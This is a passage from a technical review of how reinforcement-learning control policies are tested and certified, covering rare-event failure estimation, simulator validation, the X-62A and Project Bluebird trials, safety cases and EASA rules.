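- One samples from the predicted failure region, favouring settings that are common in operation.

Finally, the program evaluates the statistical model instead of the simulator at 250,000 grid points and adds up the operational probability of the points it classifies as failures.

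Moss and colleagues tested the three choices on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions, using 90 runs. Refining the boundary alone gave an average error of 94%, exploring alone gave 4.4%, and all three together gave 3.6%. A program that only refines what it has already found can miss a whole failure region, as can sampling from a badly placed proposal.

Moss and colleagues then applied the method to a neural network that finds runways in camera images, part of an autonomous cargo aircraft. They varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 simulated images, and the estimated failure probability was 0.58%. Plain sampling would have found about six failures in the same number of images. Nobody knows the true probability for this network, and they warn that the estimate depends largely on the assumed frequencies of angles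 and distances. They report that the work supplements ordinary DO-178C procedures in the aircraft's certification.

A grid of settings works for two quantities but not for a gust that changes at every time step. With only ten gust levels at each of 20 steps, the grid would have 10<sup>20</sup> points. Shifting every gust by the same amount doesn't work well either, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights at all its steps. If the proposal raises each gust by half a standard deviation for 200 steps, the average squared weight, which is 1 in plain simulation, rises to about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>, and a handful of runs would dominate the estimate.

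Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, let the proposal depend on the state s of the system. A neural network looks at the state at each step and chooses the distribution for the next disturbance. With d for the operational distribution of disturbances and q for the network's, a run has the weight

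$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{d(x_t \mid s_t)}{q(x_t \mid s_t)}$$

The network can leave most disturbances unchanged and alter only those that matter. In a model of the F-16's ground collision avoidance system, it increased the error in the measured roll angle just before the aircraft was due to pull up, which delayed the manoeuvre.

The four test systems had failure probabilities between 2 and 7 in 100,000. The table shows each method's average absolute error over ten trials of 50,000 runs.

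| System | Plain simulation | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right. The cross-entropy method, which used one distribution for all states, sampled falls in only one direction and underestimated the failure probability by about 54%. Its estimates varied little between trials, so repeating the analysis would not have revealed the mistake. Delecki and colleagues calculated the "true" probabilities from 10 million plain runs. These contained only about 200 to 660 failures per system, so the "true" values have errors of about 4% to 7%, and the smallest errors in the last column may be partly luck.

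### Acceptance tests for black-box policies

A buyer may have to judge a policy without seeing its weights, reward or training records. GS and colleagues designed *CORE-RL* for this situation. The buyer supplies observations, receives actions, and counts failures over 10,000 runs at each of several noise levels. A policy passes at a given noise level if the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its failure rate is at most 5%. Each bound uses a higher confidence level than usual, so that the bounds for all nine levels of one kind of noise hold simultaneously with 90% confidence.

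One policy for steering a simulated car failed on 4.60% of runs without noise. The upper bound on its failure rate was 5.10%, above the 5% limit, so *CORE-RL* rejected it. An ordinary 90% bound for a single noise level would have been about 4.9%, and the policy would have passed. The rejection means that the evidence was inconclusive, not that the true failure rate exceeds 5%. The buyer could have planned a longer test in advance.

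The buyer can map the conditions in which the policy is acceptable by repeating the test at each noise level. The best policy for reaching a goal failed on 2.9% of runs without noise and on 3.0% with the highest level of random noise in its actions. It failed on 39% with moderate random noise in its observations, so it is acceptable with noisy actuators but not with noisy sensors.

Disturbances described as adversarial had almost no effect when applied to the same policy's observations, with a failure rate of 2.9% at the highest level. An adversarial disturbance should do more harm than random noise of the same size, so the two kinds may use different scales. A buyer should check this before accepting a claim that the policy resists attack.

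The guarantee covers only the tested policy. It assumes that runs are independent, each with a fresh random start and fresh noise, and that the buyer's simulator matches real operation. GS and colleagues leave real deployments to future work. They trained one policy per method and task, so their results cannot show that one training method is reliably better than another.

In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) try to show which states are safe as well as how often the policy fails. They define a safe region with a barrier certificate, a function like the one in a shield. Proving that the system never leaves this region requires an exact model of its behaviour, so they instead fit the function to 1,000 sampled runs and accept a 0.1% chance that the resulting bounds are wrong.

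The method draws two boundaries, one strict and one lenient. States between them are doubtful, and the developers train the policy further on starting points that lead to those states. The bounds on the probability of a violation narrowed from 11–41% to 9–18% for a simulated four-legged robot, and from 21–48% to 10–15% for a cart balancing a pole. Even the better result allows a violation on up to about one run in seven, so for now the method is useful mainly for choosing what to train on.

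The guarantee rests on two strong assumptions. Every starting state must be safe, and the sampled runs must represent those in deployment. If a starting state proves unsafe, Prashant and Easwaran suggest removing it from training, but operators would then also have to keep the real system out of it. There is a problem with the published formula too. For k violations in N runs, with a boundary that has |φ| adjustable numbers, it can be written as

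$$\epsilon \ge \frac{m + \sqrt{2m\ln(1/\delta)}}{N}, \qquad m = k + |\phi| - 1$$

When m is zero, the formula gives a violation probability of zero after a single clean run. The theorem it is derived from gives 0.69% even after 1,000 clean runs. The formula is therefore too optimistic, and an assessor should calculate the bound from the theorem.

### Whether testing can show one failure in a billion hours

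About 3,000 failure-free runs can support a limit of one failure in 1,000, but the limit for catastrophic aircraft failures is one in a billion per hour. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing can support such a claim. Their example is a limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which is ten times as strict. Seeing the first failure would take about 10 billion hours of operation, which is 1.14 million years with one copy of the system or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

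Finding and fixing bugs doesn't shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as its developers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion but defend the requirement. At one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, so the limit is not excessive. They conclude that testing, fault removal, redundancy and good engineering practice, even combined, are not enough for complex software.

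They also warn that a fix may introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired program must come largely from a new period without failures. This applies even more to a learned policy, because retraining can change its behaviour in any situation.

One reply is that simulated tests need not run in real time. Butler and Finelli accept this for systems that receive inputs rarely, but a flight controller handles ten or more a second. Today, one machine can run 2,048 simulated environments in parallel. If each ran in real time, 3 billion hours of testing would take one machine 167 years, or 1,000 machines about two months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that inexpensive simulation has eased the problem of test length. They add that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the program that judges each result are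 completely trustworthy.

If the policy in the gust example fails only in gusts above 6, its failure probability is about one in a billion. Plain simulation would need about 100 billion runs to estimate that probability with a 10% error. Importance sampling, a rare-event simulation method, needs only about 690 runs if it draws gusts from a distribution centred on 6. It does not rely on the assumption in Butler and Finelli's calculation that tests sample inputs as often as they occur in operation.

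Rare-event simulation also assumes that the testers know or can find every important failure region. This is reasonable when stronger gusts bring the aircraft steadily closer to failure. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software failures often come from particular combinations of events rather than too much of any one stress, so near misses give no warning. A learned policy in a physical system can fail in either way. Rare-event simulation can therefore estimate the probability of failures that testers understand, but it cannot rule out an isolated failure that no search has found. The estimate also depends on the simulator's probabilities for extreme gusts, which few people will have measured.

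Evidence gathered before testing can also shorten the test. Suppose an assessor believes beforehand that a system fails either once in a billion hours or once in a million hours, and that the two rates are equally likely. The worse system has only a 5% chance of running 3 million hours without failure, so if the system does so, the assessor can be 95% sure it is the better one. Without the earlier evidence, the test would have to be 1,000 times longer. But if the worse possibility is one failure in 100 million hours, that system has a 97% chance of passing the same test, and the assessor's confidence rises only from 50% to 51%. The shorter test therefore works only if earlier evidence has already ruled out failure rates between one in a million and one in a billion hours.

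In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues accept that expert judgement will remain part of such arguments and want a formal treatment of the experts' confidence. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in a billion uses. In the worst case, the remaining 1% is the probability that the system fails every time, so the chance of failure on the next use could be as high as 1%.

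In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini suggest treating evidence of good development, such as formal proof, as support for the claim that a program has no faults. A program without faults will never fail, however long it runs. A proof can plausibly justify confidence in that claim for a small program, but there is much less evidence to support it for a neural network whose weights nobody can trace to requirements.

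Standards and practitioners remain divided over statistical testing. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends it at the standard's strictest level, but also states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is probably not practical in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require such measurement, and developers who do only what a standard requires may miss chances to reduce risk.

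The limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget, and Littlewood and Strigini deny having set a universal number for it. Where the evidence falls short of the requirement, they suggest that authorities could refuse approval or relax the requirement for the first years of service. Relaxing it would be a political decision about acceptable risk, and they want authorities to present it as one.

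## Checking that simulated results hold in the real world

The failure probabilities in the previous section describe how a policy behaves in a simulator. If developers trained the policy in that same simulator, testing it there cannot reveal the simulator's errors. Suppose the forest drone can brake at 8 m/s² in the simulator but only 6 m/s² in reality. At 10 m/s, the policy learns to start braking 6.75 metres from a tree, which always leaves half a metre to spare in the simulator. It could complete 3,000 simulated runs without a failure, enough to support a claim that it fails at most once in 1,000 runs. The real drone would hit the tree at 4.4 m/s every time, and more simulated runs would make the developers more confident in the incorrect failure rate.

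Training tends to make such errors matter more because it favours whatever earns reward in the simulator. If the simulated brakes are stronger than the real ones and late braking saves time, the policy learns to brake late. Domain randomisation covers this error only if its ranges include the real braking rate. A second simulator can also help. Curcio and colleagues' first-stage quadrotor policies passed their statistical test but failed to complete a flight in a more detailed simulator. But two simulators built from the same data sheet may both have the wrong braking rate.

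### Wrong physics, wrong sensors, wrong frequencies

A simulator can be wrong about how the machine moves, what its sensors report, or how often each condition occurs, and each kind of error needs its own check.

To check the physics, engineers start the simulator in the same state as a recorded real run, give it the same commands at the same times, and compare the two paths. Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* for a simulator of the airspace controlled from the London Area Control Centre. The simulator is a digital twin, meaning that it was built to match one real system using data from that system. They replayed a week of traffic from July 2019. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the twin's error averaged 16.8 knots in airspeed and 566 feet per minute in descent rate, compared with 23.0 knots and 1,009 feet per minute for BADA,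 the standard industry model. The twin is clearly better, but a steady error of 566 feet per minute would add up to 1,000 feet, the required vertical separation, in less than two minutes.

The simulator also has to reproduce how much real runs vary. Pepper and colleagues compared simulated descents with real ones excluded from the model's training data. For the time taken to reach the bottom of the descent, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance was 0.158, meaning that the shares of simulated and real flights that had finished descending differed by at most 15.8 percentage points at any elapsed time. The Wasserstein distance, roughly the average shift that would turn one set of times into the other, was 31.8 seconds. They admit that such distances are hard to interpret, and no regulator has set thresholds for them. The distances also barely reflect rare events. If one descent in 10,000 is dangerously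 slow and the simulator never produces it, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance changes by at most 0.0001.

Engineers can check the simulated sensors by running the policy on recorded sensor readings and on simulated readings of the same scene, then comparing its actions. How realistic the simulated readings must be depends on the safety requirement. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework* (Topan, Anand and colleagues), which describes the chip company's own approach for road vehicles, gives two examples. Replaying recorded sensor data is enough to count false emergency braking, because the decision to brake is itself the failure. To test a turn across traffic, the simulator has to generate what the cameras would have seen once the car leaves its recorded path. No recording of that view exists, so engineers cannot check the simulated view directly.

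The third kind of error is the hardest to notice because every individual run can look correct. In the gust example, the policy fails whenever a gust exceeds 4, and the simulated gusts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the real standard deviation is 1.1, the average gust is still 0 and the average run looks the same, but the failure probability is about 4.4 times as high (0.000138 instead of 0.0000317).

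About 200 independent wind measurements would be enough to detect a standard deviation of 1.1. Rare storms are harder to detect. Suppose 1% of gusts come from storms with a standard deviation of 2, and the rest are as the simulator assumes. Failures become about eight times as frequent, but the overall standard deviation rises by only 1.5%, and detecting that rise would take nearly 10,000 measurements. Developers should therefore look for records of extreme conditions, such as storm data from weather stations, as well as measuring the wind on ordinary days.

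Developers who used importance sampling can correct wrong frequencies by recalculating the weights of the failed runs, without repeating any of them. If they correct the standard deviation to 1.1, a failure in a gust of 4.5 contributes 0.000239 to the estimate instead of 0.000045. Correcting the physics or the sensors changes the runs, so developers have to repeat them and probably retrain the policy.

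Frequencies can also change after approval. Topan and colleagues recommend comparing the conditions and failure rates that customers encounter with those assumed during development.

### What a credibility assessment asks

Someone has to decide whether the simulator's remaining errors are small enough for its results to count as evidence. NASA first issued its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, in 2008, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, and issued a revised version, 7009B, in 2024. Its credibility scale has eight factors, each graded from 0 to 4. They include whether the program solves its equations correctly, whether its results match reality, where its input data came from, how uncertain the results are, and how much the results change when the inputs change slightly.

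On the original scale, a simulation reached level 2 for validation if it agreed with experiments or other simulations on small problems, level 3 if it agreed with experiments on the problem of interest, and level 4 if it agreed with data from the real system in operation. NASA sets no universal pass mark. The level needed depends on the consequences of a wrong decision and on how much the decision relies on the simulation. That reliance is close to total when an authority approves a policy almost entirely on simulated runs.

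UN guidance on testing automated vehicles asks similar questions under five headings:

- Capability: what can the simulation tools do, and what are the risks of using them?
- Accuracy: how closely do they reproduce measured data?
- Correctness: are their data and algorithms sound?
- Usability: what training and experience do their users need?
- Fitness for purpose: do they suit this vehicle and its operating domain?

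UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance systems and came into force in September 2024, includes a credibility assessment for manufacturers that submit virtual tests. The UN's vehicle regulators planned to vote in June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving, so manufacturers should check which text now applies to their system.

Pepper and colleagues found no comprehensive framework for assuring digital twins in air traffic control, and they say it is unclear whether assessors should examine a twin and the AI agent that uses it separately or together. A good reason to examine them together is that the recorded flights used to validate the twin followed instructions from human controllers. A learned policy may give instructions that no controller would, which puts aircraft into situations where nobody has checked the twin. Developers should therefore look at the situations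 the policy creates and collect real data on them where it is safe to do so.

### From software to hardware to limited trials

Developers can replace simulated parts with real ones in stages, starting with the parts that can do the least damage.

| Stage | What becomes real | What it can reveal | What is still simulated or untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | The program that will control the machine | Coding errors | The onboard computer, the sensors, the machine and its surroundings |
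| Hardware-in-the-loop | The onboard computer, and sometimes sensors or motors | Delays, overload, faulty connections | The machine's movement and its surroundings |
| Shadow mode | Live data from the real system | Missing or late data, unexpected conditions | The effect of the policy's commands |
| Limited real trial | The machine's response to the policy | Errors in the simulated physics | Conditions outside the trial's limits |

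Hardware-in-the-loop tests run in real time, so they expose problems that are missed when a simulation is paused or slowed. If the onboard computer takes 0.2 seconds longer than the simulator assumed, a drone flying at 10 m/s travels an extra 2 metres before it reacts. But the test cannot correct a wrong braking rate in the simulator, because only the computer is real and the drone's motion is still simulated.

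One of Project Bluebird's air traffic control agents had trouble with timing even without special hardware. In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon of NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider, says the team had to limit how far ahead the agent planned so it could keep up with a real-time exam. The agent then struggled with long-term planning and failed the exam. Cannon attributes this to a lack of processing power and says the underlying design was sound. An assessor would still have to treat the version with the shorter planning horizon as a different controller, because that is the version that can run in real time.

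Each stage takes more time and money than the last, so developers should fix as much as possible before moving on. If they retrain the policy because of a real trial, they need to repeat the earlier stages with the new version.

### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

Real trials are too expensive to repeat thousands of times, but a few can correct a large set of simulated runs. After each real trial, engineers run a paired simulation under the same conditions, including the measured wind and starting position, and record both results. They also run many more simulations under conditions sampled from the distribution that occurs in operation.

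Let Y be the result of a real trial and X the result of its simulated counterpart, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. With n pairs and N further simulated runs, the control-variate estimate of the real failure probability is

$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{Y}_n - \beta\,\big(\bar{X}_n - \bar{X}_N\big), \qquad \beta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

The bars are averages. The term in brackets measures whether the conditions in the real trials happened to be easier or harder than usual, according to the simulator. If N is very large, the variance of the estimate is

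$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{n}\,(1-\rho^2)$$

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. With ρ = 0.8, the factor in brackets is 0.36, so 100 real trials give as precise an estimate as 100/0.36, or about 278, real trials alone. With 10,000 further simulated runs, the equivalent is 273 trials, and with only 1,000 it is 236.

Suppose the real drone fails in 12 of 100 trials. The simulator reproduces eight of those failures and predicts no others, which gives a correlation of 0.80 and a β of 0.96. In 10,000 further simulated runs, the drone fails 10% of the time. The simulator's failure rate in the paired trials was only 8%, so the real trials probably had slightly easier conditions than usual. The corrected estimate is

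$$0.12 - 0.96 \times (0.08 - 0.10) \approx 0.139$$

The real trials alone give 12% with a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. The combined estimate is 13.9% with a standard error of 2.0 points.

Prediction-powered inference uses the same idea. Its basic version sets β to 1, so it takes the simulator's average over the further runs and adds the average difference between the paired real and simulated results. If real and simulated results vary equally, a correlation of 0.8 gives 100 real trials the precision of 250, but a correlation below 0.5 makes the basic version less precise than using the real trials alone. Choosing β from the data avoids this, though estimating it from few pairs adds some error.

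These estimates are right on average even if the simulator is inaccurate, because the real trials correct its bias. A poor simulator saves fewer real trials. But the real trials have to be representative of operating conditions. Trials flown only on calm days cannot correct the simulator's errors in strong wind.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues applied prediction-powered inference to learned robot-arm policies in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). They report needing 20% to 25% fewer real trials for similar bounds on performance. Under the variance formula, that reduction corresponds to a correlation of 0.45 to 0.5, while a correlation of 0.8 would have given a 64% reduction. The comparison is approximate because they used more cautious confidence intervals. Topan and colleagues also use a statistical tool, Sim2Val, to account for the simulator's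 realism in their safety results.

Comparing paired real and simulated flights is much less useful for rare failures. If a policy fails on average once in 1,000 flights, 100 real flights have a 90% chance of containing no failure. In that case, the paired results contain no information about how real and simulated failures are related. Even 278 real flights without a failure would support an upper limit on the failure rate of only about 1.1%. Developers can learn more from each flight by comparing margins, such as the closest distance to a tree, but estimating the probability of a rare crash from ordinary margins requires further assumptions.

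A simulator can also rank policies wrongly. For the bicycle robot, the policy that did slightly better than the others in a noise-free simulator fell over on the real machine. Curcio and colleagues' final policies, by contrast, passed their simulated tests and flew a real quadrotor. Neither comparison includes enough real trials to show how well the simulator predicts the real failure rate.

### The X-62A: from simulated to real dogfights

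The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that experimental software could fly it. DARPA used it to test whether AI agents could move from simulated to real air combat. In August 2020, an agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated dogfights. According to The Washington Times (2024), nobody had yet trained that agent to follow the rules that keep pilots safe.

Shield AI's own account, *Autonomy for the World*, describes how the company trained its X-62A agents by reinforcement learning, in millions of simulated dogfights a day against a league of increasingly capable opponents. Three other teams also supplied agents, but DARPA refers to them all only as AI agents, so some teams may have used other methods.

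*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the teams moved from software-in-the-loop to hardware-in-the-loop simulation before live flight. DARPA had also planned a stage with small aircraft but skipped it, which saved a year or more. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the first live flights took place in December 2022. These flights used a real F-16 with simulated opponents and weapons, so engineers could see how the aircraft responded to the agents' commands without the risk that a miscalculated attack would hit anyone.

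The programme manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he did not specify. The size of those differences would be the most useful result for judging how far to trust the simulator. The flights also did little to test sensor error, because the X-62A does not use real-world sensors the way a combat aircraft would have to.

The X-62A later flew against a real opponent, an F-16 with a human pilot, in September 2023. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the teams started with defensive manoeuvres, then tried offensive ones in which the aircraft flew nose to nose. They came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the remaining distance in 1.1 seconds.

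Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the AI independently but never had to during the dogfights. At 1.1 seconds from a collision, a pilot would have had almost no time to notice and correct a mistake, so the safety of the closest passes must have depended largely on the limits set for each manoeuvre and on evidence from the easier manoeuvres flown before it. The weapons were simulated, which removed another danger.

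The programme's 21 test flights show that agents trained in simulation can control a real fighter under close supervision, but they give no failure rate for any one version. Several teams supplied agents, and The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that engineers reprogrammed them almost daily. The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the campaign. Even if a single frozen policy had flown all 21 flights without a safety pilot stepping in, the flights would have shown with 95% confidence only that it needs help on at most 13% of flights.

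Frequent changes were part of the purpose. Hefron praised the aircraft for letting the teams learn and revise quickly, and later users also work this way. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes engineers who tested updates within hours and fed lessons from live flights back into their AI software. This is a good way to find and correct simulator errors. For certification, developers would then have to stop making changes and fly the final version enough times to measure its performance.

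### Project Bluebird: preparing for live air traffic

Project Bluebird shows how a team prepares to move agents from simulation to the real world, but it has not reported a live trial that would show how well they transfer. NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, which run the project, used records of more than 20 million flights to build the digital twin described earlier. They then developed five agents to control aircraft in it. Some follow written rules or search for the best plan, and one was trained by reinforcement learning.

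*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study on how to assure the learned agent, describes a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each. The network receives the aircraft's relative positions, their deviations from their routes and the time since the last instruction, and it recommends turns, climbs and descents. It is rewarded for keeping aircraft apart, staying close to planned routes and avoiding excessive instructions.

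The case study states that this agent has passed an exam based on NATS's training course for new controllers, but the published results do not support this. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports exams for two other agents, the rules-based Hawk and the optimisation-based Falcon, and neither passed.

Agents could practise on about 30 exercises, but the three half-hour exam exercises were held out and hidden from the agents' developers. Instructors watched each run, and a certified assessor gave final grades for safety, controlling, planning and coordination. In January 2025, Falcon was satisfactory only in coordination, and Hawk was not satisfactory in any category. In August, after changes to its rules, Hawk was satisfactory in every category except safety.

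The safety grades show why the project did not rely on a simulator's automatic score. Falcon and Hawk both kept aircraft separated throughout, so a count of separation violations would have given each a perfect result. The assessors marked them down because controllers must ensure separation in advance, so that aircraft remain safe even if a pilot responds late or the wind changes. Real flights are likely to differ from simulated ones in these conditions. Comments on Hawk listed one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation.

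To check the simulated exam, the team replayed trainees' instructions from the college simulator in the twin and compared the aircraft's paths in the two simulators. Average errors in the three exam exercises were at most 0.26 nautical miles horizontally and 37 feet vertically, far below the instructors' limits of 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet. Up to 8% of aircraft in an exercise exceeded a limit, and the team checked these by hand. This is good evidence that the agents took the same exam as human trainees, but it is little evidence of how they would handle live traffic, because the airspace was fictional and the aircraft were simulated.

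The next planned step is a shadow trial in 2026, which Karp and Iannotta describe in the magazine *Aerospace America*. An agent would receive live data on aircraft over England but send its instructions only to digital copies of them. Researchers would then compare its performance with that of the controllers on duty. The main safeguard is a physical restriction that lets data leave the operations room but lets nothing back in, so none of the agent's instructions could reach a pilot.

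In January 2026, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) still listed the shadow trial as an aim. In June, NATS (2026) described showing Bluebird to European partners in its research laboratory but did not mention a live trial.

A shadow trial would test the agent on real data and a real mix of traffic. According to the case study, the learned agent trained on clean, complete information, whereas live radar and flight plans can be late, wrong or missing. The trial would test the simulated physics less well, because once the agent turns a digital aircraft that the real controller leaves on course, their paths diverge and the twin has to simulate everything the digital aircraft does next. Researchers can't tell from the live data whether the real aircraft would have turned as quickly.

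The twin models typical performance for each aircraft type, so it cannot yet detect from live radar that a particular aircraft is climbing slowly. Researchers also have to set up emergencies in the twin by hand, such as radio failures. A few weeks of shadow running might not include any emergencies, so researchers would need to test those separately.

The case study then describes a hypothetical supervised trial with real aircraft. The policy would be frozen and would only recommend instructions, which a human controller could accept, change or reject before speaking to the pilot. A safety officer would watch the trial, and a system would record every recommendation and response. The controller would be the main safeguard, but people who mostly monitor a reliable system gradually lose track of the situation. According to the case study, this could leave the controller unable to step in quickly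 when the policy makes a bad recommendation. The trial would therefore have to test the controller and the policy together, for example by inserting bad recommendations in a simulator and measuring how many the controller catches.

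## Making the case for certification

Test results alone do not show that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers have to explain what the results imply, which assumptions they depend on and what could still be wrong. A safety case sets this out as a top claim, the sub-claims that support it and the evidence for each sub-claim. Imrie and colleagues build theirs as the work proceeds, with each stage of AMLAS-RL adding part of the argument.

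### A safety case for the forest drone

Suppose the makers of the forest drone want approval for the claim that the drone, running version 7 of its policy, is acceptably safe for delivering packages over uninhabited forest in daylight and in wind of up to 4.5 m/s. "Acceptably safe" here means that the drone comes within 0.25 metres of an obstacle on at most one flight in 1,000.

The claim assumes that operators measure the wind and keep the drone on the ground when it is too strong, that each wind speed occurs as often in the tests as it does over the forest, and that the simulated drone brakes, turns and detects trees as the real one does. Given these assumptions, six sub-claims must also hold. They are shown here with invented evidence.

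| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements cover every serious hazard | STPA and a review of recorded flights | Nobody listed walkers on a footpath |
| The search found the important kinds of failure, and retraining removed them | Three kinds of search, which found 15 of 20 planted faults | Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones |
| The frozen policy meets the limit in the simulator | 2,995 held-out runs without a violation | Earlier versions may have failed tests that nobody reported |
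| The simulator is accurate enough | Braking measurements and 100 paired real and simulated flights | All the real flights took place on calm days |
| The drone runs the policy that the team tested | Hardware-in-the-loop tests and a comparison of outputs | The onboard computer may respond late when it is hot |
| Operators can keep the drone inside its operating domain | A wind gauge and a written procedure | The wind may rise after take-off |

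The top claim depends on all six sub-claims. An assessor who is 95% sure of each one can be only 74% sure of them all if the doubts are independent, and only 70% sure in the worst case. To guarantee 95% overall, the assessor would have to be more than 99% sure of each. There is good reason to examine the simulator first, because the evidence for both the second and third sub-claims comes from it, and a wrong braking rate would defeat both.

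If the test flights took place only on calm days, they don't support the claim that the aircraft is safe up to its wind limit. They also aren't evidence against the claim, as a recorded crash would be. The makers can address the doubt by flying in stronger wind or by lowering the wind limit to match the flights they have. If they do neither, the safety case should record the doubt and name the person who accepted it.

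The claim is specific to version 7, so a retrained version 8 would need new test results, though the hazard analysis and braking measurements would still apply.

### What SAFE-RL's questions add

Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) warn that safety cases can reinforce bias, because a team that starts from the claim "the policy copes with wind" will tend to look for evidence that it does. Their SAFE-RL framework, introduced in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, puts questions instead of claims beneath its goals. Its three goals (readiness for the real world, risk management and human control) divide into ten subgoals and 17 questions. Developers have to support each answer with evidence, either from a list of options or in their own words.

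Two of the researchers and an outside expert each applied the questions to their own project. The abstract describes all three as small-drone applications, but the text lists two with drones and one with small ground vehicles. One drone project was about avoiding obstacles and keeping drones apart, and the other was about saving battery and planning routes. The published results are sample answers to two of the questions and include no measurements of whether any system became safer.

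One question asks whether the system can detect unfamiliar or hostile conditions. For the obstacle-avoidance project, the answer was to measure how far each observation x lies from the training data, using the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here μ is the average training observation, and Σ describes how much the quantities vary and how they vary together. Suppose a drone's motor power and climb rate have a correlation of 0.9 in training. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, the distance is about 1.5. If power is 1.5 standard deviations above average and climb rate is 1.5 below, the distance is 6.7. Neither reading is unusual alone, but together they suggest a problem, such as ice on the rotors. The distance measures unfamiliarity, not danger, so a tree straight ahead might score very low.

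The researcher on the route-planning project admitted having no complete answer and assumed that the drone would already carry some kind of anomaly detection. The published table still has a tick beside this answer. The other sample question is whether the human overseer can see the factors that affect safety. For both drone projects, the answers described planned displays. For the ground vehicles, the answer was "not applicable", because nobody oversees them except the people training them. An assessor should treat that as a finding, since nobody else can step in.

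The questions help expose gaps like these, but they include no pass marks. A team could truthfully answer "yes" about a detector that misses nine out of ten unfamiliar situations. To use that answer in a safety case, the team would have to measure how often the detector misses such situations and how often it raises false alarms.

### Europe: general rules first

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing general rules before it approves many applications. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which EASA describes as a response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. Reinforcement learning is due to follow. Comments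 closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

EASA's guidance has gone further than its proposed rules. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on AI, which adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the human may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August, but the document is still labelled "Proposed Issue 3" on EASA's consultation page, so the latest final version is Issue 02, which covers AI that assists people or works with them. The rulemaking task is also based on Issue 02, according to its terms in EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*.

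The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) summarises the opening chapters of EASA's Proposed Issue 03. Developers must justify the correctness, completeness and representativeness of what the system learned from, including training scenarios. For a policy trained in a simulator, these scenarios take the place of a dataset. The evidence must also show that the system can handle situations it never encountered in training. EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour, and aims to keep the remaining uncertainty within known bounds.

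The description of the operating domain stands in for the missing trace between requirements and weights. Developers who cannot explain why the policy chose an action can at least show that it did so in conditions they had declared and tested. This evidence is weaker than a trace, because a policy can act wrongly within its domain. Representative scenarios also would not expose a faulty reward. The delivery vehicle's published formula would reward collisions however varied the scenarios were, so developers should include the reward and its history in the safety case whether or not a regulator asks for them.

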